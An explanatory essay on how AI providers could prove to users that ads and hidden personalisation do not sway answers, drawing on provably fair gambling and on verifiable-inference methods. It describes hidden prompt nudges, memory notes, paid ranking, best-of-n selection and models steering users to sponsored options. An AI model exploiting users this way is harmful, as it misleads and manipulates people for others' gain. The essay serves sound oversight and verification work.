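# How an AI provider could prove to users that it is not secretly manipulating them

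## What a provider would have to prove

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) with a chat interface. The model runs on computers that its provider owns or rents, and users see their messages and the replies but not what happens in between. Two people who ask the same question may get different replies, and neither can tell from the text whether the reason is harmless or the provider is using something it has learned about one of them.

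Providers can promise not to manipulate users secretly, but at present users get little more than that promise. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company running a model for others could train a bias into it or add an undisclosed instruction before the user's message, and that users who can't check can only take the company's word. Online casinos faced the same problem earlier, and they, their regulators and independent laboratories have developed several kinds of evidence to address it. Whether that evidence could work for an AI provider depends on what exactly the provider is promising.

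### OpenAI's promise about advertising

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, its low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles for these ads. The one named "answer independence" begins with "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company added that it optimises answers for what helps the user most and keeps ads separate and labelled. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a slightly different promise in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you."

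OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses an ad by matching it to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads, and shows it separately from the answer. Personal information therefore affects which ad the user sees, but OpenAI promises that ads do not affect the answer.

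OpenAI repeated that promise on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), when its advertising business had reached an annualised $1 billion in revenue. By then most campaigns used per-click pricing or bidding optimised for outcomes, so OpenAI would earn more from answers that made users slightly more likely to click. This gives the company a motive to manipulate answers, but it isn't evidence that the company has done so. EconoTimes reported in October, in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), that the advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes the replies, which suggests that it has not. An OpenAI representative had already told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). These claims may well be true, but users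 have no way to confirm them.

The separation is also a policy, which can change. *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* (Search Engine Land, December 2025) relayed a report that the company had discussed ads within or alongside ChatGPT's answers. *Reimagining advertising with AI* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots sponsored by a business that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Answer independence covers ChatGPT's own replies, so users can rely on it only if they know whether ChatGPT or a Sponsored Agent is replying.

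What would it mean, precisely, for ads to have no influence? Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. π stands for some commercial intervention in the system and ∅ for none, and "do" means that somebody actively sets that condition. If the assistant would recommend a certain hotel in 20 of 100 runs without an advertising deal and in 35 of 100 with one, the influence is 15 percentage points. Answer independence amounts to claiming that this difference is zero for every product and every user. The user sees only one answer, from one of the two conditions.

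Qiu and Mei's definition also covers cases that Altman's wording leaves out, such as a provider favouring its own products without payment from anyone. Companies that do not sell ads face the same difficulty. Anthropic has said that its assistant Claude will stay ad-free and that advertisers will not influence its responses, but users cannot check this from the chat window.

### How a model draws its words

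A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random in line with those probabilities, which is called sampling. Say a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and the reply so far is "I would book the". The model gives the (invented) Aurora a probability of 50%, the Bairro 30% and the Castelo 20%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 means the Aurora, anything from 0.5 to 0.8 the Bairro, and anything above that the Castelo. A draw of 0.62 adds the Bairro to the reply, and the model moves on to the next token.

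The numbers come from a random number generator. Some generators measure physical noise, but much software uses a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always yields the same sequence, so anyone who later gets the seed can repeat the draw and check it. It also means that someone free to choose the seed can choose the result. In a language model, this value is called the sampling seed. With the same model, text and seed, a second run should reproduce the answer, apart from small rounding differences between chips and software, which Ong and colleagues show can grow over a long computation.

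### Where tailoring could enter

Let the Castelo be the advertiser, and follow the Lisbon question through the provider's system.

The provider first chooses which model receives the request. It could keep two versions under one name, one of them with altered weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and users could not tell from the chat window which one they had. The software then assembles the text that the model will read, starting with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. Adding one line that asks the model to mention the Castelo where suitable might be enough to sway its recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which, after a soft nudge, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

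Below the system prompt, the software may insert stored memory, such as notes from earlier chats or a profile of the user. A note that the user spent freely on their last trip would bias the recommendation without mentioning a brand. Qiu and Mei observe that a commercial signal in memory keeps affecting later conversations at no further cost and does not expire on its own.

A provider could also influence answers through retrieved documents, the web pages or tool results that the model consults before answering. For example, it could let advertisers' bids raise some pages in the ranking. The reply would look normal, and an outsider would need the search index or the ranking scores to notice, which providers do not usually share. Outside services can also place ads in the tool results a model reads, without the provider's involvement. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a measurement study of ad-serving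 tools, examined such ads from services that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI systems.

The provider can generate several complete replies and deliver the one it prefers. Even if the model recommends the Castelo only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent replies does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A provider that delivered such a reply whenever there was one would more than quadruple the hotel's share of recommendations. Users couldn't detect this selection by reading a reply, because the model could have produced the same text by chance.

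Training comes before all of this and is the hardest to see. If a provider trained its model on signals such as ad clicks, the bias would be in the weights, and there would be no secret instruction in the prompt or profile for anyone to find. The model's replies need not even name the sponsor. Qiu and Mei imagine a question about fatigue where the reply dwells on vitamin deficiency rather than on how the person lives, which benefits companies that sell supplements.

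### Which personalisation is the problem

Plenty of tailoring is welcome. If the Lisbon traveller once mentioned using a wheelchair, few people would object if the assistant suggested only hotels with step-free access and said why.

Undisclosed personalisation is any use of information about a user to shape an answer without telling them. The assistant might infer from old chats that the traveller earns well and leave out the cheap hotels without saying so. Even if the traveller likes the result, they cannot correct a wrong guess they do not know about or ask to see the missing hotels.

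Exploitative personalisation means tailoring an answer to a user's weaknesses, for someone else's benefit and against the user's interests. Suppose the traveller has written that they sleep badly and dread being tired for a job interview. The assistant dwells on street noise at the cheaper hotels and steers them to the Castelo, which is more expensive and no quieter. A label would not make this acceptable, and might not protect the traveller much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 61.2% of participants picked a promoted book when a chatbot pushed it, against 22.4% when a search page only ranked promoted books higher. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly lower the share who picked one with the chatbot.

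Help and exploitation are not always this easy to distinguish. Qiu and Mei give the example of advice to check reviews before buying, where the same words may be good sense or a way of sending customers to a particular review site.

### Four separate claims

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptography and AI, put the core of the checking problem into one equation: Output = Program(Input). The reply should be what the stated program produces from the stated input. Since a language model also draws at random, it helps to write the seed out as well:

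Output = Program(Input, Seed)

The same-system claim holds if every user gets the declared model and instructions. Its value to users depends on how much the provider declares. If the declaration covers the weights and the system prompt but not the program that ranks search results, the claim can hold even when the model reads pages that advertisers have paid to move up the rankings.

A provider is unlikely to publish the weights of its best model just to declare them, but it can publish their hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same string. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, beginning with 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". No one has published a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless the file can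 be guessed. A published hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a value that fixes a secret without revealing it. If the provider later changes even one weight, the file will no longer match the hash. The hash alone does not show which file the servers ran.

The full-input claim is true if no information about the user entered the computation except what the provider showed them. A hidden profile of the traveller would violate the claim, but what the traveller types during the conversation would not, because it is visible on their screen.

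The honest-draw claim is that nobody selected the random choices behind an answer for their effect on the user. It applies both to choosing the seed and to drawing ten replies and delivering one.

The conduct claim is that the declared system, working as declared, does not exploit its users. No term of the equation corresponds to this claim, because it concerns whether the program itself is decent. Allen and colleagues also distinguish between doubting that the output came from the program and doubting that the program does what people want. The certificates they describe address the first doubt.

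Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold:

| What the provider does | Claim that fails | Why the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one user in ten, picked by lot, to an undeclared model that favours the Castelo | Same system | No personal data goes in, nobody picks the seed, and the declared model is harmless |
| Adds a hidden note, "spends freely", to the text that the declared model reads | Full input | Model, instructions and draw are as declared, and without the note the system treats users well |
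| Draws ten replies and delivers one that names the Castelo | Honest draw | The declared model wrote all ten from text that the user could see |
| Gives everyone the same declared model, which has learned to play on worries that users mention | Conduct | Nothing is hidden, swapped or selected |

The last case matters most for manipulation. The sleepless traveller openly volunteers the weakness to a model that is the same for everybody. The provider could prove the other three claims perfectly, and the model would still talk the traveller into the more expensive hotel. Conversely, a provider can break one of those claims without manipulating anyone. Ong and colleagues note that a provider may secretly run a model at lower numerical precision to save money. That breaks the same-system claim and cheats customers on quality.

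OpenAI's answer independence would need support on all four counts, since ads could reach an answer by any of these routes.

### Why compare with gambling

Gambling is a useful comparison because its conflict of interest is so obvious. The operator profits when customers lose and runs the computation on its own machines, where customers can't see it, yet it must still persuade them to play. An AI provider with advertisers has a milder conflict, since it also earns money by serving users well, but its computation is also hidden and it also needs users' trust. The gambling industry has had to offer more than promises. In "provably fair" games, for instance, players can recompute the results themselves.

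Gambling also has an exact measure of how bad the deal is. Return to player, or RTP, is the share of all stakes that a game pays back in the long run, and the house edge is the rest. A roulette wheel with a single zero has 37 pockets, and a winning $1 bet on one number returns $36, including the stake. The RTP is therefore 36/37, or about 97.3%, and the house edge is about 2.7%. A player who makes a thousand such bets loses about $27 on average, though the result of any one evening can be far above or below that. The house has this edge even when the wheel is honest, and a player who knows the figure can decide whether the game is worth playing. The Lisbon traveller has no such figure for the assistant's advice, so the conduct claim is harder for an AI provider even to state than it is for a casino, let alone prove.

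## Commit-and-reveal proofs in online gambling

For dice, roulette and similar games, an online casino can give players proof of much of its claim that draws are honest. It commits to a secret random value before the bet and reveals it afterwards, and the player repeats the calculation to check the result. Cryptographers developed the method around 1980, before online gambling existed, so that people could play a fair game without meeting.

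### From telephone coin flips to Bitcoin casinos

If Alice tosses a coin while on the telephone with Bob and he calls heads, he has to accept whatever result she reports. Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) solved this problem for a divorced couple deciding who gets the car. Blum used number theory, but a hash function makes the idea simpler. Alice writes down "heads" or "tails" followed by a long random string, and reads Bob the hash of the whole text. Bob makes his call. Alice then reads out the text, and Bob hashes it to check that she has not changed it. Without the random string, Bob could hash the words "heads" and "tails" himself before making his call and see which one matched.

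Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman had already described a protocol for a whole card game in *Mental Poker* (1979). Bob encrypts each of the 52 cards and sends them to Alice in shuffled order. She returns five, which Bob decrypts as his hand. She picks five more for herself, adds her own layer of encryption and sends them to Bob, who removes his layer but still can't read the cards. Alice then removes her layer and sees her hand. After the game both players reveal their keys, so each can check that the other played honestly.

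Bitcoin casinos adopted commitments in the early 2010s. Many had anonymous owners and no licence, so players had little else to rely on. SatoshiDice, which opened in 2012, published hashes of its daily secrets in advance and computed each result from that day's secret and the identifier of the player's Bitcoin transaction. The transaction did not exist when the site published the hash, so the site could not have picked its secret to beat that bet. Later sites let people bet from an account balance and replaced the transaction identifier with a value the player chooses.

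### How a provably fair roll works

*Dice Audit* (2026) examines a dice game at the online casino Duel using ProvablyFair.org's audit framework, and includes enough real data to follow a bet from start to finish. Players choose a target and bet on whether a roll between 0.00 and 100.00 will land over or under it.

The casino first generates a server seed of 32 random bytes and shows the player its SHA-256 hash. The player accepts the client seed that the software suggests or types in another. A third input, the nonce, starts at 0 and goes up by one with each bet, so one pair of seeds can produce many different rolls.

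When the player bets, the casino's server combines the three values with HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The server seed is the key K, and the message m consists of the client seed and the nonce with a colon between them:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

H is SHA-256, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The output is 32 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Nobody can predict them without the server seed, and anyone with all three values can reproduce them.

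The software still has to turn bytes into a roll. Four bytes are enough for one result, according to *Solving the Trust Issue with Online Gambling*, an explanation of one such scheme. A further counter, the cursor, supplies more bytes for games that need them. (Drawing 52 cards at four bytes each takes 208 bytes, or seven runs of HMAC-SHA256.) A common rule reads the four bytes as the digits of a fraction in base 256. Suppose they are 127, 64, 32 and 16:

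x = 127/256 + 64/256² + 32/256³ + 16/256⁴ ≈ 0.49707

There are 10,001 possible rolls, from 0.00 to 100.00 in steps of 0.01. The software multiplies x by 10,001, drops everything after the decimal point and divides by 100:

roll = floor(10001x)/100 = floor(4971.2…)/100 = 49.71

Duel's software instead treats the four bytes as one whole number, here 2,134,908,944, and takes the remainder after division by 10,001. The remainder is 5,475, which gives a roll of 54.75. Both rules are fair, but a bet on "over 50" would win under Duel's rule and lose under the other. A casino that commits to its seed but keeps its conversion rule secret could therefore still choose the result, so players also need to know the rule in advance.

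Four bytes can take 4,294,967,296 values, which do not divide evenly among 10,001 rolls. Some rolls get 429,454 of those values and the others get 429,453. The difference is far too small to matter to a gambler, but Duel removes it anyway by discarding values above a cut-off and using the next four bytes instead. *Dice Audit* gives this cut-off as 4,294,960,534, which is not a multiple of 10,001. The correct figure is 4,294,959,453. The error does not affect players because the code computes the cut-off itself.

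The casino has to keep the server seed secret while it is in use, because a player who knew it could calculate every later roll. Once the player switches to a new seed, the casino reveals the old one. One of the bets in the audit looks like this:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Hash shown before the bet | bb009c347e8f… |
| Client seed | G3blCQBWQdVfM8sx |
| Nonce | 0 |
| Bet | Over 22 |
| Roll | 25.28 |
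| Payout | 1.2809 times the stake |
| Server seed revealed later | 808eaef57ae9… |

The player hashes the revealed seed, compares the result with the hash from before the bet, and then recomputes the roll. The player can also check the payout. Of the 10,001 possible rolls, 7,800 are above 22, and 0.999 × 10,001 / 7,800 ≈ 1.2809, which confirms a house edge of 0.1%.

Small practical details can make the check unreliable. A dishonest site could later display a different hash, so players need to save the original. Duel hashes the 32 bytes of the seed, not the 64 characters shown on the screen, so a player who hashes the characters will get a mismatch and may wrongly suspect fraud. A dishonest casino could also rig a checking tool on its own website. Holder's *fair*, a free program that recomputes results for games compatible with those of the casino Stake, runs on the player's own computer instead.

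The auditors recomputed 6,200 live bets at Duel, and every one matched. This is strong evidence that the casino did not swap the seed after seeing the bets. It is also strong evidence that the casino did not adapt rolls to the player, for example by making the next roll worse after a win or a raised stake, because the formula uses only the two seeds and the nonce. For dice, the check also covers much of the same-system and full-input claims, because the whole program fits on one screen and the player eventually knows every input. Users of an AI assistant don't have the program, and most would not have the means to run it.

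### Why the order of the seeds matters

All 6,200 bets would still have matched if Duel had picked its server seeds to make players lose. Recomputation confirms that the casino used the seed it committed to, but not how it chose that seed.

Suppose a player makes 100 even-money bets of one unit with a house edge of 1%. The player wins each bet with a probability of 49.5% and loses one unit overall on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 units. If the casino already knows the client seed and can guess the bets, it can generate 1,000 server seeds before committing to one, calculate how the session would go under each, and keep the one that is worst for the player. The worst of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the player can expect to lose about 1 + 3.24 × 10 ≈ 33 units. The casino then publishes the hash of this seed and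 follows the rest of the procedure exactly.

| Server seeds tried | Player's expected loss over 100 bets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit |
| 10 | 16 units |
| 100 | 26 units |
| 1,000 | 33 units |
| 1,000,000 | 49 units |

Testing a thousand seeds against a hundred bets takes 100,000 HMAC calculations, which an ordinary laptop can finish in under a second. A single session would not prove that the casino cheated, because about one honest session in a thousand goes this badly for the player.

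The casino needs to know more about the player's bets in some games than in others. On most slot machines the player chooses only the stake, so sessions are easy to simulate. In dice the player can switch between "over" and "under". Few people choose by privately tossing a coin before each bet, but doing so would take away nearly all of the casino's advantage, because a bad roll for one side is a good roll for the other.

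The proper remedy is for the player to set the client seed after seeing the hash. When the casino commits to a server seed, it then can't foresee the rolls that any candidate would give, so it has no basis for choosing one that favors it. Chainlink's *What Is Provably Fair Randomness?* explains that the client seed's purpose is to stop the operator from calculating a losing result in advance. This works only if the user submits the seed after the casino commits. Browsers often generate a client seed automatically using the casino's code, so *Provably Fair Code*, a guide for players, recommends changing the seed before the first bet so that the site does not know it beforehand. One operator, Nootiih, builds the right order into its game. Its *Dice game* explains that the server seed exists before the player specifies a client seed and is replaced only when the player updates the client seed.

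An outsider can't tell from the revealed seeds and nonce which seed came first. Only a player who changed the client seed personally, or who has trustworthy timestamps, knows that the casino had no chance to select favorable seeds. Duel lets players change their client seed, but the automated test for this in *Dice Audit* only asserts that true equals true, with a note that the auditors checked the feature by hand.

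Games with many players at once need another solution, because no single player can supply the client seed. In a crash game, for example, a multiplier climbs until it suddenly stops, and everyone who has not cashed out by then loses. The Bitcoin casino Bustabit used a chain of hashes. It hashed a secret value, then hashed the result, and repeated this millions of times. It published the last link and played through the chain backwards. Players can hash the value behind each game and check that they get the value behind the previous one, but they can't work out the next value, because that would require reversing the hash function. To show that it had not picked a chain that favored it, Bustabit announced that it would mix in the hash of a particular future Bitcoin block, which nobody knew when the casino committed to its chain.

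### What the draft GLI-19 standard would require

Until recently, gambling sites used these proofs mostly by custom. Gaming Laboratories International, a company that tests gambling equipment, also writes technical standards that regulators can adopt in whole or in part. It issued a draft of version 4.0 of its online gaming standard on 7 July 2026, and its *Executive Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a formal framework for provably fair games among the additions.

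Under section 5.5 of Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-19* (2026), the casino must generate the server seed with a cryptographically secure random process and publish its hash before accepting a wager or starting the game. It may not change the seed after that. The client seed must come from the player, or from the player's device before the round, and the casino may not alter it. If the casino uses one server seed for several games, it must use a nonce or similar counter to make each outcome unique. The documentation must be detailed enough for an independent party to write its own verification program.

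Section 6.6.3 requires the casino to disclose the algorithm to players, including every step from the seeds to the outcome, and to reveal the seeds and nonce when the game is over. Players must also have a tool that reproduces the outcome exactly, which can be open-source software, third-party software or part of the casino's own platform. A casino that uses one server seed for many bets can't reveal it after the first bet without letting players predict the remaining outcomes, so the rule presumably means that it must reveal the seed once it stops using it.

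These rules do not close the seed-selection gap, because they don't require the casino to publish the hash before the client seed is generated. The casino only has to publish the hash before the wager, and the client seed only has to exist before the round. A casino could meet every deadline in the two sections and still choose its server seed to suit the client seed. A player's device could generate the client seed on Monday, and the casino could try a thousand server seeds that night and publish the hash of the one worst for the player on Tuesday morning, before the first bet.

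Other parts of the draft forbid games from discarding or replacing random outcomes because of their value, and require a testing laboratory to examine the source code for anything that could undermine fair play. A casino that threw away 999 seeds because they were too favorable to the player would surely break the spirit of those rules. But the player would then be relying on the laboratory to have found the offending code, which commit-and-reveal was supposed to make unnecessary. A short addition to the draft would fix this by requiring the casino to show the hash before the player sets the client seed, and to ask for a new client seed whenever it changes the server seed.

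The latest finished version seems to be 3.0, which Gaming Laboratories International (2020) announced in July 2020. The company does not appear to have issued a final version 4.0 by early December 2026.

### An honest draw can still be a bad bet

A provably fair game can still have a house edge, as an honest roulette wheel does. On a bet with a 50% chance of winning, a dice site that pays 1.998 times the stake keeps 0.1% of all stakes on average and one that pays 1.9 times keeps 5%, even if their rolls are identical and every seed matches its commitment. The GLI-19 draft accepts games with a return to player (RTP) as low as 75% unless a regulator decides otherwise. A player could verify every round of a game with a 75% RTP and still lose a quarter of all stakes on average.

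Players who know the payouts and probabilities can calculate the edge themselves, as in the Duel example, and it may differ from the edge displayed. *Dice Audit* notes that Duel's interface may display "Zero Edge" where the audited edge is 0.1%. The difference in money is tiny, but the seeds would still match if it were large.

### Knowing the result in advance

The casino holds the server seed and receives the client seed, so it can work out every roll before the player bets. A commitment stops it from changing those rolls but not from looking at them. Some operators advertise that they generate results before players bet. SBC News' *CSGOEmpire winning skins integrity battle through its provably fair dynamics* (2019) describes a roulette game whose operator presented this as a mark of transparency.

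CSGOEmpire was one of many sites where people gambled with skins, decorative weapon designs from the video game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* that players can trade for real value. Analysts put the value of skins wagered in 2016 at $7.4 billion, according to Kotaku Australia. People who streamed their own betting to large audiences did much of the advertising.

One of them was Mohamad "moE" Assad, a well-known *Counter-Strike* commentator sponsored by the site CSGODiamonds. In June 2016 Assad published messages showing that the site had told him the results of bets before they took place. According to Kotaku Australia, he wanted to force CSGODiamonds to pay money it allegedly owed him, but the plan backfired. Further evidence showed that he had been playing with the house's money, and that the owners topped up his account whenever it ran out. He later said in an interview that the site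 had paid him more than $90,000 in partnership fees, plus $300,000 for referring customers since the start of the year.

Goodwin's *Valve Strikes Back* (2016) recounts that CSGODiamonds told its sponsored player the outcomes of virtual dice rolls in advance to make sure that he won. The site admitted giving him this information. In July 2016, Valve, the company behind *Counter-Strike*, sent cease-and-desist letters to 23 sites, including CSGODiamonds.

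Commit-and-reveal would not have exposed any of this. CSGODiamonds did not have to change any rolls, because Assad only needed to know which ones to bet on. Viewers who recomputed his wins would have found them correct. The wins misled viewers because they seemed to show an ordinary player risking his own skins and doing well, which gave people who believed it a reason to sign up. The case came to light through leaked messages and a quarrel over money.

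An insider who knows the committed value in advance can also take money directly from other players. On some sites, players put skins into a common pot, and a random percentage decides who wins it all. If the committed value is 62%, the winner is whoever owns the point 62% of the way through the pot. Suppose the others have put in $100 and the insider adds $62 at the last moment. The pot is now worth $162 and the winning point lies at $100.44, which is in the insider's share. The insider wins everyone else's $100 at no risk, and the revealed value still matches its commitment.

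Stevivor's *CS GO betting now Twitch streamer alleged manipulating odds* reported a similar allegation. The journalist Richard Lewis had obtained chat logs that he said showed the streamer PhantomL0rd asking the programmer of the site CSGO Shuffle for the percentages of rolls in order to time bets. The streamer had not yet responded to Lewis's questions. PCGamesN reported a claim by the man behind the rival site CSGOEmpire that CSGO Wild's provably fair system was staged and that it used bots to play against its customers. His example was an account created the day before with a suspicious record of wins and losses. A rival has an interest in making such a claim, so it is weaker evidence than CSGODiamonds' own admission. Seeds could not confirm or refute the claim, because they do not show who owns an account.

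In 2014, a gambler at the Bitcoin dice site Primedice found a way to make the server reveal a seed that was still in use. Knowing the coming rolls, the gambler won around 2,400 bitcoins, then worth roughly $1 million, according to the operator's later account. The mathematics of the scheme was sound, but the software released the seed too early. A casino that offers this kind of proof must reveal seeds on request, thousands of times a day, without ever revealing one that is still in use.

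### Getting paid

A casino can still refuse to pay a win that the player has verified. *Dice Audit* explicitly excludes wallets, payments, custody of players' money, server security and operations outside the game logic. These limits are reasonable for an examination of a dice formula, but they leave a dishonest operator many other ways to cheat.

Richard Lewis described several ways of doing so in a report on sites where customers pay to open virtual cases containing random skins. As Dot Esports summarised it, he accused such sites of skewing their "provably fair" algorithms, inventing winners, favouring sponsored players and delaying payouts. Customers with the published algorithm and an independent tool might have caught the skewed draws. To catch invented winners or late payments, they would have needed the site's account records and bank statements. If a site refuses to pay, revealed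 seeds can help show that it owes the money, but only if a regulator or court will look at them. Most skin sites in 2016 had no licence, and many of their customers were minors.

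## Proving which model, instructions and random seed produced an AI answer

An AI provider could misuse random draws much as a casino could by trying a thousand server seeds before committing to one. Suppose the declared model, with harmless instructions, names a certain sponsor in 5% of its answers to some question. The provider generates 16 answers and delivers one that names the sponsor whenever there is one. The share of users who see the name rises to

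1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Evidence about the model and the text alone would not expose this trick. It works whenever the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, is above zero. (At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.) Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that above zero, a provider can claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of being picked. Users therefore also need evidence about the random numbers.

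### Fixing the random numbers in advance

Most modern software for running language models draws tokens with the Gumbel-max method, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. The model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The software uses the seed to generate a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it to gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), and picks the token with the highest total

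zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where T is the temperature. With this conversion, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. At a temperature of 1, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as logits, so the choice between the three Lisbon hotels might go like this:

| Hotel | Probability | ℓ | u | g | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 50% | −0.69 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.61 |
| Bairro | 30% | −1.20 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
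| Castelo | 20% | −1.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.94 |

The Bairro wins. If the other two random numbers had stayed the same, the Castelo would have needed a number above about 0.79 to win. A provider that can pick the seed can keep trying seeds until the Castelo wins.

The remedy used by dice sites also works here. The provider publishes the hash of a secret, the user's device then sends a random value, and the provider's software combines the secret with that value to make the sampling seed. After the provider reveals the secret, anyone with both values can recompute every u in the table.

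AI users may not need the provider's half, because someone looking for a hotel, unlike a gambler, gains nothing by predicting the result. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set the seed for each request, which the widely used program vLLM already supports. A provider might still want a secret of its own if it fears that people will search for seeds that get a model past its refusals, but it would have to commit to that secret first. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a proof system that takes random values from both sides, but states that the system does not protect against a provider that keeps trying different values of its own. Such a provider could still raise the sponsor's share from 5% to 56%.

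A provider could try 16 trivial variations of the input instead of 16 seeds, because even with the same seed, an extra full stop in the system prompt or a different order of search results can change the answer. To prevent this, the user's device should hold back its random value until the provider has sent a hash of the complete input. This adds one exchange of messages per answer, or several if the assistant keeps searching the web while it works.

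Finally, the provider could fake a technical error whenever it dislikes an answer, hoping the user's next try produces a better one. This gains it little. If it replaces one in ten of the answers that leave out the sponsor with an error, users see errors on 9.5% of their requests, but the share of answers that mention the sponsor rises only from 5% to about 5.5%, because the second attempt also has only a 5% chance of mentioning it. The user's device needs to count the errors, though, because the provider's own app could otherwise hide them and retry hundreds of times.

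### What a record of an answer would contain

To check an answer later, the user needs a record of everything that went into it. The provider should deliver this record with the answer and sign it, so that the provider cannot deny having issued it.

| Item | Form | Cheating it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and number format | Hash | Another model, or a cheaper version of the same one |
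| System prompt | Full text, or a hash | Secret instructions |
| Memory and profile notes | Full text | Undisclosed facts about the user |
| Retrieved pages and tool results | Full text, in order | Hidden or inserted sources |
| Program that selects notes and ranks pages | Hash | Paid or personalised ranking |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Values | A changed draw |
| Seeds | Hash of the provider's secret beforehand, both values afterwards | Choice among samples |
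| Answer | Full text | Later edits |

The user has to be able to read the personal items in the input. If the provider published only a hash of the note "spends freely", it couldn't change the note later without being detected, but the traveller wouldn't know the note existed. Song's system keeps hidden prompts and other inserted text secret while proving that the provider used them as committed. This protects trade secrets, but it would satisfy the full-input claim only if the provider also showed each user the parts that concern them.

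The ranking program matters because personal data can affect an answer without appearing in the text the model reads. For example, a search tool might put expensive hotels first for a traveller whose profile suggests wealth, but the model would read only ordinary web pages. A record listing those pages would be accurate but wouldn't show that the provider had used the profile to rank them.

The provider must also give everyone the same hashes. Otherwise it could run a special model for one user and put that model's hash in that user's records, and the hash would still match the model. Public logs, covered in the next section, address this problem.

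### Published system prompts

Some providers already publish one item in the table, the system prompt. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. It promised to add a review step for prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Anthropic had been publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024.

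Publishing system prompts lets outsiders compare versions and ask why a line appeared. It also makes it riskier for a provider to secretly use a different prompt, since an employee could expose the lie. But a published file is only the provider's claim about what its servers use. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. If such code adds instructions to the input, the published file may not include them. Users can ask an assistant to repeat its system prompt, but the model may refuse or make something up.

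A record could link an answer to the published prompt by including a hash of the prompt, which the user could compare with a hash of the published text. But the provider could record the right hash and still run the model with a different prompt, so somebody has to check that the answer follows from the record. There are three ways to do this without relying on trusted hardware or on statistical tests of the outputs alone.

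### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that an answer follows from the committed weights and inputs without revealing the weights. Most of a language model's computation is multiplication of large matrices, and checking a product takes far less computation than calculating it. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Calculating A × B in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 50 million. If the checker does the arithmetic modulo a large prime p, the probability of missing an error in C is at most 1/p.

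This simple test requires the checker to have the matrices. Modern proof systems let the provider commit to the matrices instead of sharing them, then use the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of billions of terms to a claim about a single random point. For steps other than addition and multiplication, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses both techniques. The chance of passing off a false statement can be made very small. Song's target is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

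The main obstacle has been the time it takes to generate a proof. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). Ong and colleagues multiplied zkLLM's times by the number of tokens and estimated that a 2,000-token answer would take several weeks. That estimate looks too high. *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, gives a proving time per parameter and token for zkLLM that implies the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. Proving one pass over a finished answer of that length might therefore have taken about 13 minutes.

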